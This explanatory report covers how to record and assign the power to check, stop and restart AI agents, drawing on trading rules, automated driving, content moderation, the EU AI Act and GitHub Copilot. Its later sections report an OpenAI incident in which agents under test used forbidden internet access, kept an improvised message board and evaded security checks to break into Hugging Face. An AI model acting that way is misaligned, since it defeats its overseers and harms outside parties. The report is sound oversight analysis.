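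Rules from 2025 for companies that trade crypto-assets for clients keep this approach. They explicitly cover investment decisions in which a person and an algorithm both take part, according to Springlex's online copy, *RTS on record keeping* (2025).

The trading report also has no field for a check or an override. Under these rules, a report on the Citigroup trades of May 2022 would show who made the decision and who or what executed it, but not that the trader had overridden hundreds of soft blocks.

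A company with several AI agents would do better to write one good record per action than to reconcile several poor ones after an accident. Financial firms face a similar problem when they report trades. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) estimates in its *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) that firms spend between €1 billion and €4.2 billion a year on three related reporting regimes. The range is wide because ESMA scaled it up from a small survey. ESMA attributes the cost mainly to duplicated reports, frequent rule changes and the work of reconciling two firms' reports of the same trade, more than to the amount of data.

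#### Automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, sets rules for cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane without the driver's constant attention. Every such car must have a data storage system that records changes of control between the driver and the automated system. It stores an entry when, among other things:

- the system switches on;
- the system switches off, and whether the driver did this with the off switch or by steering, braking or accelerating;
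- the system asks the driver to take over, and why, for example because a motorway exit is approaching, something has failed or the driver is not responding;
- the system starts an emergency manoeuvre or brings the car to a stop because nobody has taken over.

Each entry includes the type of event, the reason, the date, the time to within a second and the software version. If several events share a timestamp, the record must still show their order. This matters after a crash because the order shows whether the driver braked before or after the system signalled for help.

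The car records when control changes hands, so an investigator can infer who was driving at any moment in between without an entry for every movement of the steering wheel. A company could record standing permissions in the same way. It would store one entry when the manager's exception for faulty headphones starts and another when it ends, and each refund would need only a reference to the exception. But one missing entry makes the record misleading until the next entry. If the shop fails to record that the exception has ended, every later refund will seem to have had permission.

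The regulation also treats a request and a response as separate events. A car that has asked the driver to take over has not yet handed over control, just as a refund in the supervisor's queue does not yet have her approval. A single entry reading "escalated to a person" would not separate the request from the response, and the timeout would again look like a human decision.

#### Content moderation

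The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to separating a check from the authority to act. When an online platform removes or restricts a post, Article 17 requires it to give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automation to find the content and whether it used automation to decide what to do about it. Platforms also send these statements to a public database run by the European Commission.

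The database has one field for automated detection, with the values yes and no, and another for automated decision, with the values fully, partially and not automated. If a model flags a post and a moderator removes it, the detection was automated and the decision was not. If a user reports a post and software removes it without human review, only the decision was automated.

The fields are well designed, but the platforms fill them in themselves. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 156 million statements from the database's first two months. According to the statements, platforms mostly used automated means to detect content and decide what to do about it. The exception was X, formerly Twitter, which reported no automation.

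In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable part of the data was inconsistent, and X's was the worst, so X's claim that people made every decision deserves suspicion. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal and colleagues (2024) examined 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database's structure leaves platforms a lot of discretion in what they disclose.

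The value "partially automated" leaves room for discretion. It could describe a moderator who studied a model's recommendation for five minutes, a moderator who confirmed 300 recommendations in an hour, or software that removed a post and left a person to handle the appeal. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, because the database has no field for the moderator's time or for the rule that let the software act. Inside a company, the software can record the type of decider from the event itself, so nobody has to choose a label afterwards, when some labels look better than others. If a supervisor's click releases a refund, the gate stores "person", and if the refund goes out because the time limit expired, the gate stores "timeout".

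### When an agent uses a person's login

Even a well-designed record can name a person for something an agent did. Suppose a support worker signs in to the payment service and lets an agent work through her account. The agent refunds $250 while she is at lunch. The payment service receives a valid request from her account, so it records her name, and nothing in its log distinguishes the agent's refunds from hers. The same thing happens when a coding agent uploads changes with a programmer's key.

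She may then have to answer for payments she never saw. Sharing logins with agents also weakens the shop's controls. If the shop requires one person to propose a refund and another to approve it, an agent using her login could propose it and one using the supervisor's login could approve it, and the log would show that two people had acted.

The simplest remedy is to give each agent its own account. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposed framework for managing the identities of AI systems, would also give every agent a permanent identifier that is cryptographically tied to its model version and configuration and appears in every log entry. Each agent would have a named human owner who is accountable in practice as well as formally. But an agent's own account does not show whom the agent was working for at the time, which matters if one agent serves forty support workers.

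#### The actor claim

An internet standard from 2020 can carry both identities. OAuth is a widely used system for giving software limited access to an account, and it works with tokens, which are digital passes that a program presents with each request. RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describes how a program can swap one token for another, and it distinguishes two ways of acting for somebody:

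- In impersonation, the program receives the person's rights and becomes indistinguishable from her. The payment service has only her name to log.
- In delegation, the program keeps its own identity and acts as her representative. The token contains her name as the subject and the program's name in a separate part, the actor claim.

With delegation, the shop's payment service would receive a token with the support worker as subject and the refund agent as actor. If the refund agent passes the job to a payments agent, the payments agent becomes the actor, and the refund agent moves to a second actor claim nested inside the first. An auditor can read the chain from the inside out to see who acted, earliest first. The standard treats the nested names as information only, so the payment service must consider just the subject, the current actor and the token's other main contents when it decides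 whether to allow the request.

The actor claim helps only if the company chooses delegation, because the standard also allows impersonation. The payment service then has to store the actor along with the subject, or its log will still contain only the support worker's name. Even then, the token shows that the agent was acting for her in general, but not that she agreed to this refund, so the shop still needs the decider and the source of authority in its own record.

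#### Standards work in 2026

RFC 8693 was written before today's agents, and standards bodies are still working out what to add. The 2025 proposal *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents* would have the login page identify the particular agent, so that the user consents to that agent and not just to the application it runs in. The proposal is an Internet-Draft at the IETF, the organization that publishes internet standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless it is renewed. The IETF's WIMSE working group is developing ways for programs to prove their identity to each other across different systems, which agents could also use.

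In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre in the United States published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The centre requested comments on how to identify agents, limit what they may do, and link their actions to a person's authorization in a log that nobody can secretly alter. These are the right questions, but the paper is an early step towards a demonstration project and sets no requirements for companies.

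None of this helps an outsider who encounters a harmful agent but cannot see its owner's records. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace such an agent through the vendor that hosts its model. A website plants distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it. When the agent does, the canary passes through the vendor's servers, where the vendor can search for it and identify the session and the customer's account. The method does not require every agent to register in advance, but it works only for agents whose model runs on a vendor's servers. The account it identifies may also belong to another employee whose login the agent borrowed.

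### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has three main provisions on logs for high-risk systems, which will apply from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system:

- Article 12 requires that the system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that help the developer and the user to monitor it.
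- Article 19 requires the developer to keep the automatically generated logs that are under its control, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law says otherwise.
- Article 26 places a similar duty on the organization that uses the system, also for at least six months.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) says Article 12 is meant to let regulators verify that a system operated as intended and met its obligations. But Article 12 contains no general list of log fields, and for most systems it does not expressly require the log to show whether a person, a rule or a model made a decision. A company could store thousands of events about a hiring tool and still be unable to prove that a person considered a particular applicant.

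The exception is remote biometric identification, where Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match. For these systems, Article 12 requires the record to include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Proposition 1 implies that the law should require this last field, because the two-person rule depends on it.

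The six-month minimum may be too short. A customer who notices a wrong charge in an annual statement, or an applicant who learns of a pattern of refusals a year later, may find that the log no longer exists. Articles 19 and 26 also divide the logs according to who controls them. If the developer holds the model's verdicts and the shop holds the supervisor's approvals, neither can reconstruct a decision alone. For systems with several agents, the Singapore Consensus makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping the logs consistent.

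### The privacy cost

A record that lets an auditor reconstruct every decision contains a lot of information about people. The shop's entry for one refund might include the customer's name, their earlier complaints and photographs taken inside their home. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework that would sign every tool call and decision, gives the example of an agent that helps diagnose patients. The agent's log would hold every access to a patient's data, every intermediate reasoning step and every recommendation to a doctor. It could become a second medical file that includes diagnoses the agent considered and rejected.

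The record also exposes the staff, because the times and names for each approval show how long the supervisor spends on each case and how often she is wrong. A company might collect this data to find out whether its approvers are overloaded, and then use it in her annual review. In trading, the reports identify a responsible employee by nationality and a national identification number or, if there is none, by a code built from date of birth and name.

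Researchers face a smaller version of the same problem. *Who Owns This Agent?* withholds all the conversation logs from one of its experiments because a few contained personal information that could not be removed without distorting the data. Other researchers therefore cannot examine those logs.

The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these limits can conflict with keeping a complete audit record. They list possible remedies, such as recording selectively, blacking out details and restricting access, but do not establish which of these leave enough information for an audit.

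Most fields in a decision record need little personal data. The version of the check, the finding, the type of decider and the source of authority are not about the customer. The shop can store a reference to the photographs and a hash of them in the record, and keep the photographs in a separate system with its own deletion date. While the photographs exist, an auditor can use the hash to confirm that they are the ones the supervisor saw. Deleting the photographs leaves the chain of log entries intact, because the chain never contained them.

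A hash protects a photograph but not a telephone number, because someone can hash every possible number until one matches. The agent's reasoning is also hard to separate into safe and sensitive parts, since names and complaints can turn up anywhere in it. A company could keep the full reasoning for a few weeks, in case an engineer needs to investigate a failure, and keep the short decision record for as long as customers can still bring a claim. After deleting the reasoning, the company could still establish who or what approved a refund and under what authority, but it might not be able to find out why the agent proposed it.

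## Which team should own a check, and which should act on it?

The decision record for the $250 refund gives the source of the supervisor's authority as "Supervisor's role, up to $500". Someone had to choose that figure, and someone may be able to change it tomorrow. At least seven rights lie behind the refund, and the shop can give them to different teams:

- writing the policy, such as "a person must look at large refunds";
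- maintaining the check, which means keeping the software that applies the policy accurate and running;
- setting the threshold, such as $100;
- approving exceptions, either for one refund or for a whole batch of faulty headphones;
- stopping the agent;
- restarting it;
- auditing, which means examining afterwards how people used the other six rights.

The table shows one way to divide these responsibilities. Product builds the refund agent, security protects the shop's systems, and risk decides how much loss the shop will accept. Operations runs the support desk, where the supervisor works. Audit reports to the shop's owners.

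| Right | Product | Security | Risk | Operations | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the policy | Advises | Advises | Decides | Advises | – |
| Maintain the check | Supplies test cases | Decides | – | Reports false positives | – |
| Set the threshold | Advises | Supplies error rates | Decides | Advises | – |
| Approve exceptions | May ask | – | Decides on standing exceptions | Decides on single refunds | – |
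| Stop the agent | Can stop | Can stop | Can stop | Can stop | May ask |
| Restart the agent | Repairs it | Tests the repair | Decides | Carries it out | – |
| Audit | Gives evidence | Gives evidence | Gives evidence | Gives evidence | Decides |

The permissions in the software have to match the table. If a developer's login can still raise the $100 limit, the product team can set the threshold, even if the table assigns that right to another team. The shop can test the permissions by having each team try, in a copy of the system, to do something the table doesn't allow it to do.

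### Which rights should not sit together?

The product team should not set the refund limit if the shop judges it by how many refunds the agent handles alone. Suppose raising the limit from $100 to $200 lets the agent approve 300 more refunds a month without the supervisor, and 12 of these are false claims averaging $150. The product team can report 300 faster refunds, while the $1,800 loss appears in someone else's accounts. The higher limit may still be worthwhile, but the team that chooses it should be accountable for both the faster refunds and the losses.

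The engineers who maintain a check should not be the only people who audit it, because they will mostly test for the mistakes they thought of when they built it. If they forgot that an agent can split one refund into three, they probably won't test for that either. Someone who asks for an exception should not also approve it, for the same reason that bookkeepers separate ordering from payment.

A company assigning these rights can easily overlook the right to restart an agent. After a stop, the product team has customers waiting and perhaps a deadline, so it has an incentive to believe that its repair worked. In the table, the product team therefore repairs the agent, but the risk team decides whether it can run again.

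Other rights should be held by the same team. Whoever watches the agent should also be able to stop it, because otherwise a warning has to reach someone else before the agent can be stopped. Auditors are an exception and ask operations to stop the agent, because they would otherwise have to audit their own decisions later.

A shop with four employees cannot fill five teams. The owner could write the policy, set the threshold and decide on restarts. The developer could maintain the check, and either of the two support workers could stop the agent. An outside accountant could audit a sample of refunds each quarter.

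### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, although one of its own systems had been sending staff error messages for almost an hour and a half before trading began. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the morning in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

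Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, it installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. Old code called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003, remained on that server, and the new type of order switched it on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved this counter in 2005 without retesting the code, so the server kept sending smaller orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

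At about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts. Staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it was not linked to the router, so it could not stop the orders automatically. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

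The people who received the emails had no duty to read them. The senior staff using the monitoring tool could see the problem but could not stop it from there. The technicians could change the code on live servers, but the SEC found they lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight also had no written procedures for responding to such an incident.

According to the SEC, Knight could have averted the loss by having someone double-check the installation or by feeding the emails into its monitoring. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that stopped automatically when their losses passed a limit, but the router had no such protection.

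### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several signals it received before it stopped the tests.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
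| About 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI's account of the event gives no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call response staff | They traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert after agents' activity had made a shared service fail | Incident responders | They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
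| 19 July | The monitoring tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Security responders | OpenAI stopped the active tests by 20 July |

OpenAI does not say which team noticed the internet access in May, whom that team told, or whether it could stop anything. The on-call staff in June gave advice, but it is unclear whether they could have stopped the test themselves or who would have made that decision. The responders in July shut down a shared service, so they clearly had the power to do so.

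OpenAI also doesn't explain why the staff in June thought the test could continue. A test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking, so they may have thought the test was working as intended. If so, the useful question was whether the agents had gone beyond their assigned targets, and somebody needed to define those targets before the test began.

The restart on 7 July may have mattered more than the decision in June. By then OpenAI had closed the known weaknesses in the shared service, but agents reached the internet again on 8 July and began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time or understand the significance of the agents' messages. The on-call staff had identified the board on 27 June, but their finding had apparently not reached the people responsible for judging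 how serious the problem was.

#### What the report shows and what others infer

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than that. The responders acted on 5 July and the breach still happened, so an earlier response might not have been enough to prevent it.

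The Next Web also writes that OpenAI "knew" in late May, and that on-call staff "decided" in June that the test could continue. OpenAI itself says that a team observed the access and that the staff advised against stopping the test. These differences affect who is responsible. If the staff had the authority to decide, they may have misjudged the danger. If they could only advise, someone else should have decided, and OpenAI has not said who.

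OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This would be a real improvement in detection, but an earlier page helps only if the person who receives it stops the agents. OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the breach, and the test continued.

#### What centralised incident response changes

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, to its existing plan for safety incidents. The procedure will define which behaviour staff must escalate and how they should respond at each level of severity. It will also specify which teams must take part and who has authority to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

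Staff who receive the most serious alerts can already end the experiments involved. OpenAI's half-hour rule for pausing an activity is the kind of guidance Knight's technicians lacked, though Knight would have needed a much shorter limit. The rule does not cover cases where the research team accepts an explanation and the security team does not.

OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the page within a short time. Another planned tool would let responders halt every test of a given type across the company without finding each run separately.

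Much of this is still a plan. OpenAI says which topics the new decision rights cover but not who will hold them, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether on-call staff could stop a test on their own authority if a situation like the one in June happened again.

### Central ownership, product teams or three lines?

A company with one refund agent can assign the rights once, but a company with forty agents has to decide whether one central team should own the checks for all of them.

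The best reason for central ownership is that some problems can be seen only by looking across several teams, as when a bank's adviser agent passes details of a deal to its trading agent. A central team can also apply the lesson of one accident to every system. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. The firm changed the controls on the system involved, but according to the SEC it did not consider whether it could prevent mistaken orders from any system.

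However, a central team knows less about each product. It may not know that a batch of headphones is faulty, and may take a week to add an exception that the support desk needs today. If this happens often, product teams have a reason to bypass the check.

Product teams know what normal work looks like and have to deal with the false positives from their own checks, so they are able and motivated to correct a bad check quickly. But they also have a motive to weaken a good one, and standards will differ between teams. At Knight, for example, there were no written procedures for installing code on the router, although other groups had them for their own systems.

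Banks and other financial firms often use a compromise called the three lines model. The first line is the business unit, which takes the risk and runs the daily controls. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board.

US rules contain similar ideas. On the same page as the market access rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) includes part of a rule for dealers in derivatives traded privately, outside exchanges. The dealer rule provides for monitoring independent of the trading units, risk managers who are either independent of those units or senior to them, and periodic internal and external reviews of the risk managers' work.

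For the refund agent, product and operations would be the first line, risk the second and audit the third, much as in the table above. Security is harder to place, because it both runs a control and challenges product. If it maintains the fraud check, someone else should judge whether the check is good enough.

Knight shows how this model can fail. Its supervisory control group reviewed its controls, but a senior member of the business unit concerned had to approve the group's work. The SEC describes this arrangement but does not list it among the violations. It makes sense for the business unit to correct factual errors, but if it can also withhold approval from an unwelcome finding, the first line has power over the second. Knight's staff also disagreed about whether some of the reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that the controls existed.

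The model also deals mostly with setting and reviewing limits, which happens over weeks or months. Even after a perfect review in July, the technicians on 1 August would not have known whether they were allowed to disconnect the router. Whichever model a company chooses, it has to name someone on duty who can stop each agent without asking permission.

A sensible arrangement for most companies is to centralise the gate, the record format and the emergency stop, and let product teams write the checks that require knowledge of their product. Risk staff should set the thresholds for actions that could cause serious losses. The evidence for this is limited to a handful of accidents and reasoning about incentives, and none of these cases compares similar companies that chose different arrangements.

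### Two rules that fix who has control

#### Direct and exclusive control in US markets

A broker may let a customer, such as a hedge fund, send orders to an exchange under the broker's name. If the fund controlled the check on its own credit, it could raise its limit during a losing day and leave the broker with the debt. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, prevents this by placing the checks under the broker's "direct and exclusive control".

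The rule requires checks that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that, in practice, control means the broker must be able to monitor the checks directly and only the broker may adjust them during trading. The broker cannot hand them over to another broker just because both belong to the same corporate group.

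The broker can still use a tool that someone else built if the supplier is independent of the customer, but it must investigate whether the tool works rather than take the supplier's word for it. In *Market Access Rule*, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, reports that some firms fell short because they did not understand how their suppliers' controls worked or let a trading venue set their financial limits on its own.

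The one exception is that a broker may give a customer control over some regulatory checks, but not over the financial limits. The customer must also be a registered broker, and must be better placed to carry out those checks because it has better access to the person behind the order. The two firms need a written contract, and the first broker remains responsible if the checks fail.

For the refund agent, a similar rule would let the shop buy a fraud check but not let the check's seller change the threshold. The company that supplies the agent couldn't change it either, because that company may want the agent to look efficient. The rule would be harder to apply if the shop relied on a model as its approver, since the model's supplier can change its behaviour with an update. The shop would at least need notice of each update and time to test it.

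Exclusive control determines which company is responsible, but not which of its employees is. Knight controlled its own router, and the SEC faulted it for inadequate checks, procedures and reviews, not for giving control to an outsider.

The rule does assign one duty to an individual, the chief executive, who must certify each year that the checks comply with it. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" in place to comply, and he did not notice the error. The report he received beforehand, with certifications from eight senior employees, contained a similar error. Requiring the chief executive's signature makes someone answerable, but it does not ensure that anyone has examined the checks.

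#### GitHub's limit on approving an agent's code

GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, can write a change to a program and submit it as a pull request, a proposal that others can review before it becomes part of the project. Many projects require at least one approval before accepting a change. If the developer who asked Copilot for the change could also approve it, one person would control both the request and the review, but the agent's name on the code would make the author and reviewer look independent.

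According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the developer can approve the pull request, but that approval does not count towards the required number, and another reviewer must also approve it. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* says the purpose is to have an independent review before the code enters the project.

The limit helps only in projects that require approvals, and it can't ensure that the second reviewer reads the code. Two developers could agree to approve each other's requests without reading them. The limit does prevent one careless or dishonest developer from getting an agent's code through alone, and it takes little effort because the software enforces it.

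A different permission covers automated workflows, such as tests that run when someone submits code. Because these workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets, by default a person must click a button before they run on Copilot's changes. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced in March that a project's administrators can turn this requirement off to get test results faster. The right to remove the check is therefore separate from the right to approve one run, although in a small project the same person may have both.

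Since September 2026, a model has also been able to give an approval that counts. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes the option, which is off by default. Copilot's approval lapses if someone adds new code to the pull request, as a human reviewer's would. The announcement does not say whether Copilot can approve code that it wrote. If it can, a developer could ask Copilot for a change and have Copilot approve it, without a second person having to review the code.

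Central and local administrators share ownership of the settings for Copilot's approvals. A company's administrators can forbid the approvals everywhere or leave the choice to each organization within the company, and an organization can leave it to individual projects. A project's administrators can then limit the approvals to certain files. A company might let Copilot approve changes to documentation but require a person to approve changes to the code that handles payments. The payments project's administrators should not be able to lift that restriction, so administrators at a higher level would have to set it.

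### What authority must an overseer have?

EU law will also require companies to ensure that the people overseeing high-risk AI systems have the necessary authority, competence, training and support. Article 26 of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, does not define these terms, and it leaves organizations free to decide how to arrange the work.

Suppose a company asks a junior recruiter to oversee a tool that ranks job applicants. She notices that the tool puts almost everyone with a career break at the bottom, so she has the competence to recognize the problem. But she lacks the authority to act on it if only the head of recruitment can switch the tool off and he is on holiday. If she can switch it off but must still fill 30 posts by Friday without it, she may lack the support.

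Article 26 also requires the organization to suspend use of the system, and to inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty falls on the organization as a whole, so the recruiter's discovery helps only if the company has told her whom to alert and who can order the suspension. It would be simpler to let her suspend the tool herself and have someone senior decide whether to restart it.

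Banks can meet the separate duty to monitor the system by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them. This avoids duplicate procedures, but a bank should still check that its existing risk staff understand the AI system and can stop it.

### Who can pause and resume work at OpenAI?

At a laboratory, the most consequential stop may apply to a whole model, including its training. OpenAI's incident report describes several people and groups with a role in such decisions. On-call responders can end an experiment. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses what models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate. It makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership but does not decide for it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside management, oversees safety and security.

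OpenAI is also introducing thresholds for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning. Depending on its severity, staff would contain the problem immediately, correct it during the training run, or correct it before the next one. Clear thresholds should make it harder to argue for a few more days of training each time a problem appears, but whoever can change them during a run would still have considerable power over the outcome.

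A company can stop a model completely only if it knows everywhere the model is running. OpenAI's shutdown in July happened in stages. By 20 July, it had stopped the active runs of the hacking test, and that day it blocked new ones. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the main model behind the breach and the models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more version from the same family, which staff had since identified.

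OpenAI decides separately whether to restart each kind of work, and sets conditions on network access, monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even its lower-risk hacking tests. This process is more cautious than the restart on 7 July, but the report does not name the person or group who must agree to end a pause.

Outsiders have had less power. After the breach, OpenAI worked with METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, on an independent assessment of the agents' behaviour, and with the security company CrowdStrike on its own investigation. OpenAI describes their work as review and advice, with no right to stop a model or prevent a restart. According to The Next Web, METR and Redwood found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid people, which matters for oversight.

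Public authorities have also acted mainly after the event. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and that 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. It argues that the EU's duty to report serious incidents may not cover the research model that did most of the hacking, because that duty begins when a company puts a model on the market.

Placing outside evaluators inside a laboratory would let them notice problems earlier, but access alone would not let them stop anything. If an evaluator found at 3 a.m. that agents had reached the internet, she would have to persuade an employee to act. A laboratory might reasonably hesitate to let an outsider halt a costly training run indefinitely, since she would not bear the cost of a mistake. It could instead let her pause the run for, say, 72 hours, and allow only the board's committee to end the pause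 early or extend it. The committee would need to receive her evidence directly, not only a summary from the team whose work she had stopped.
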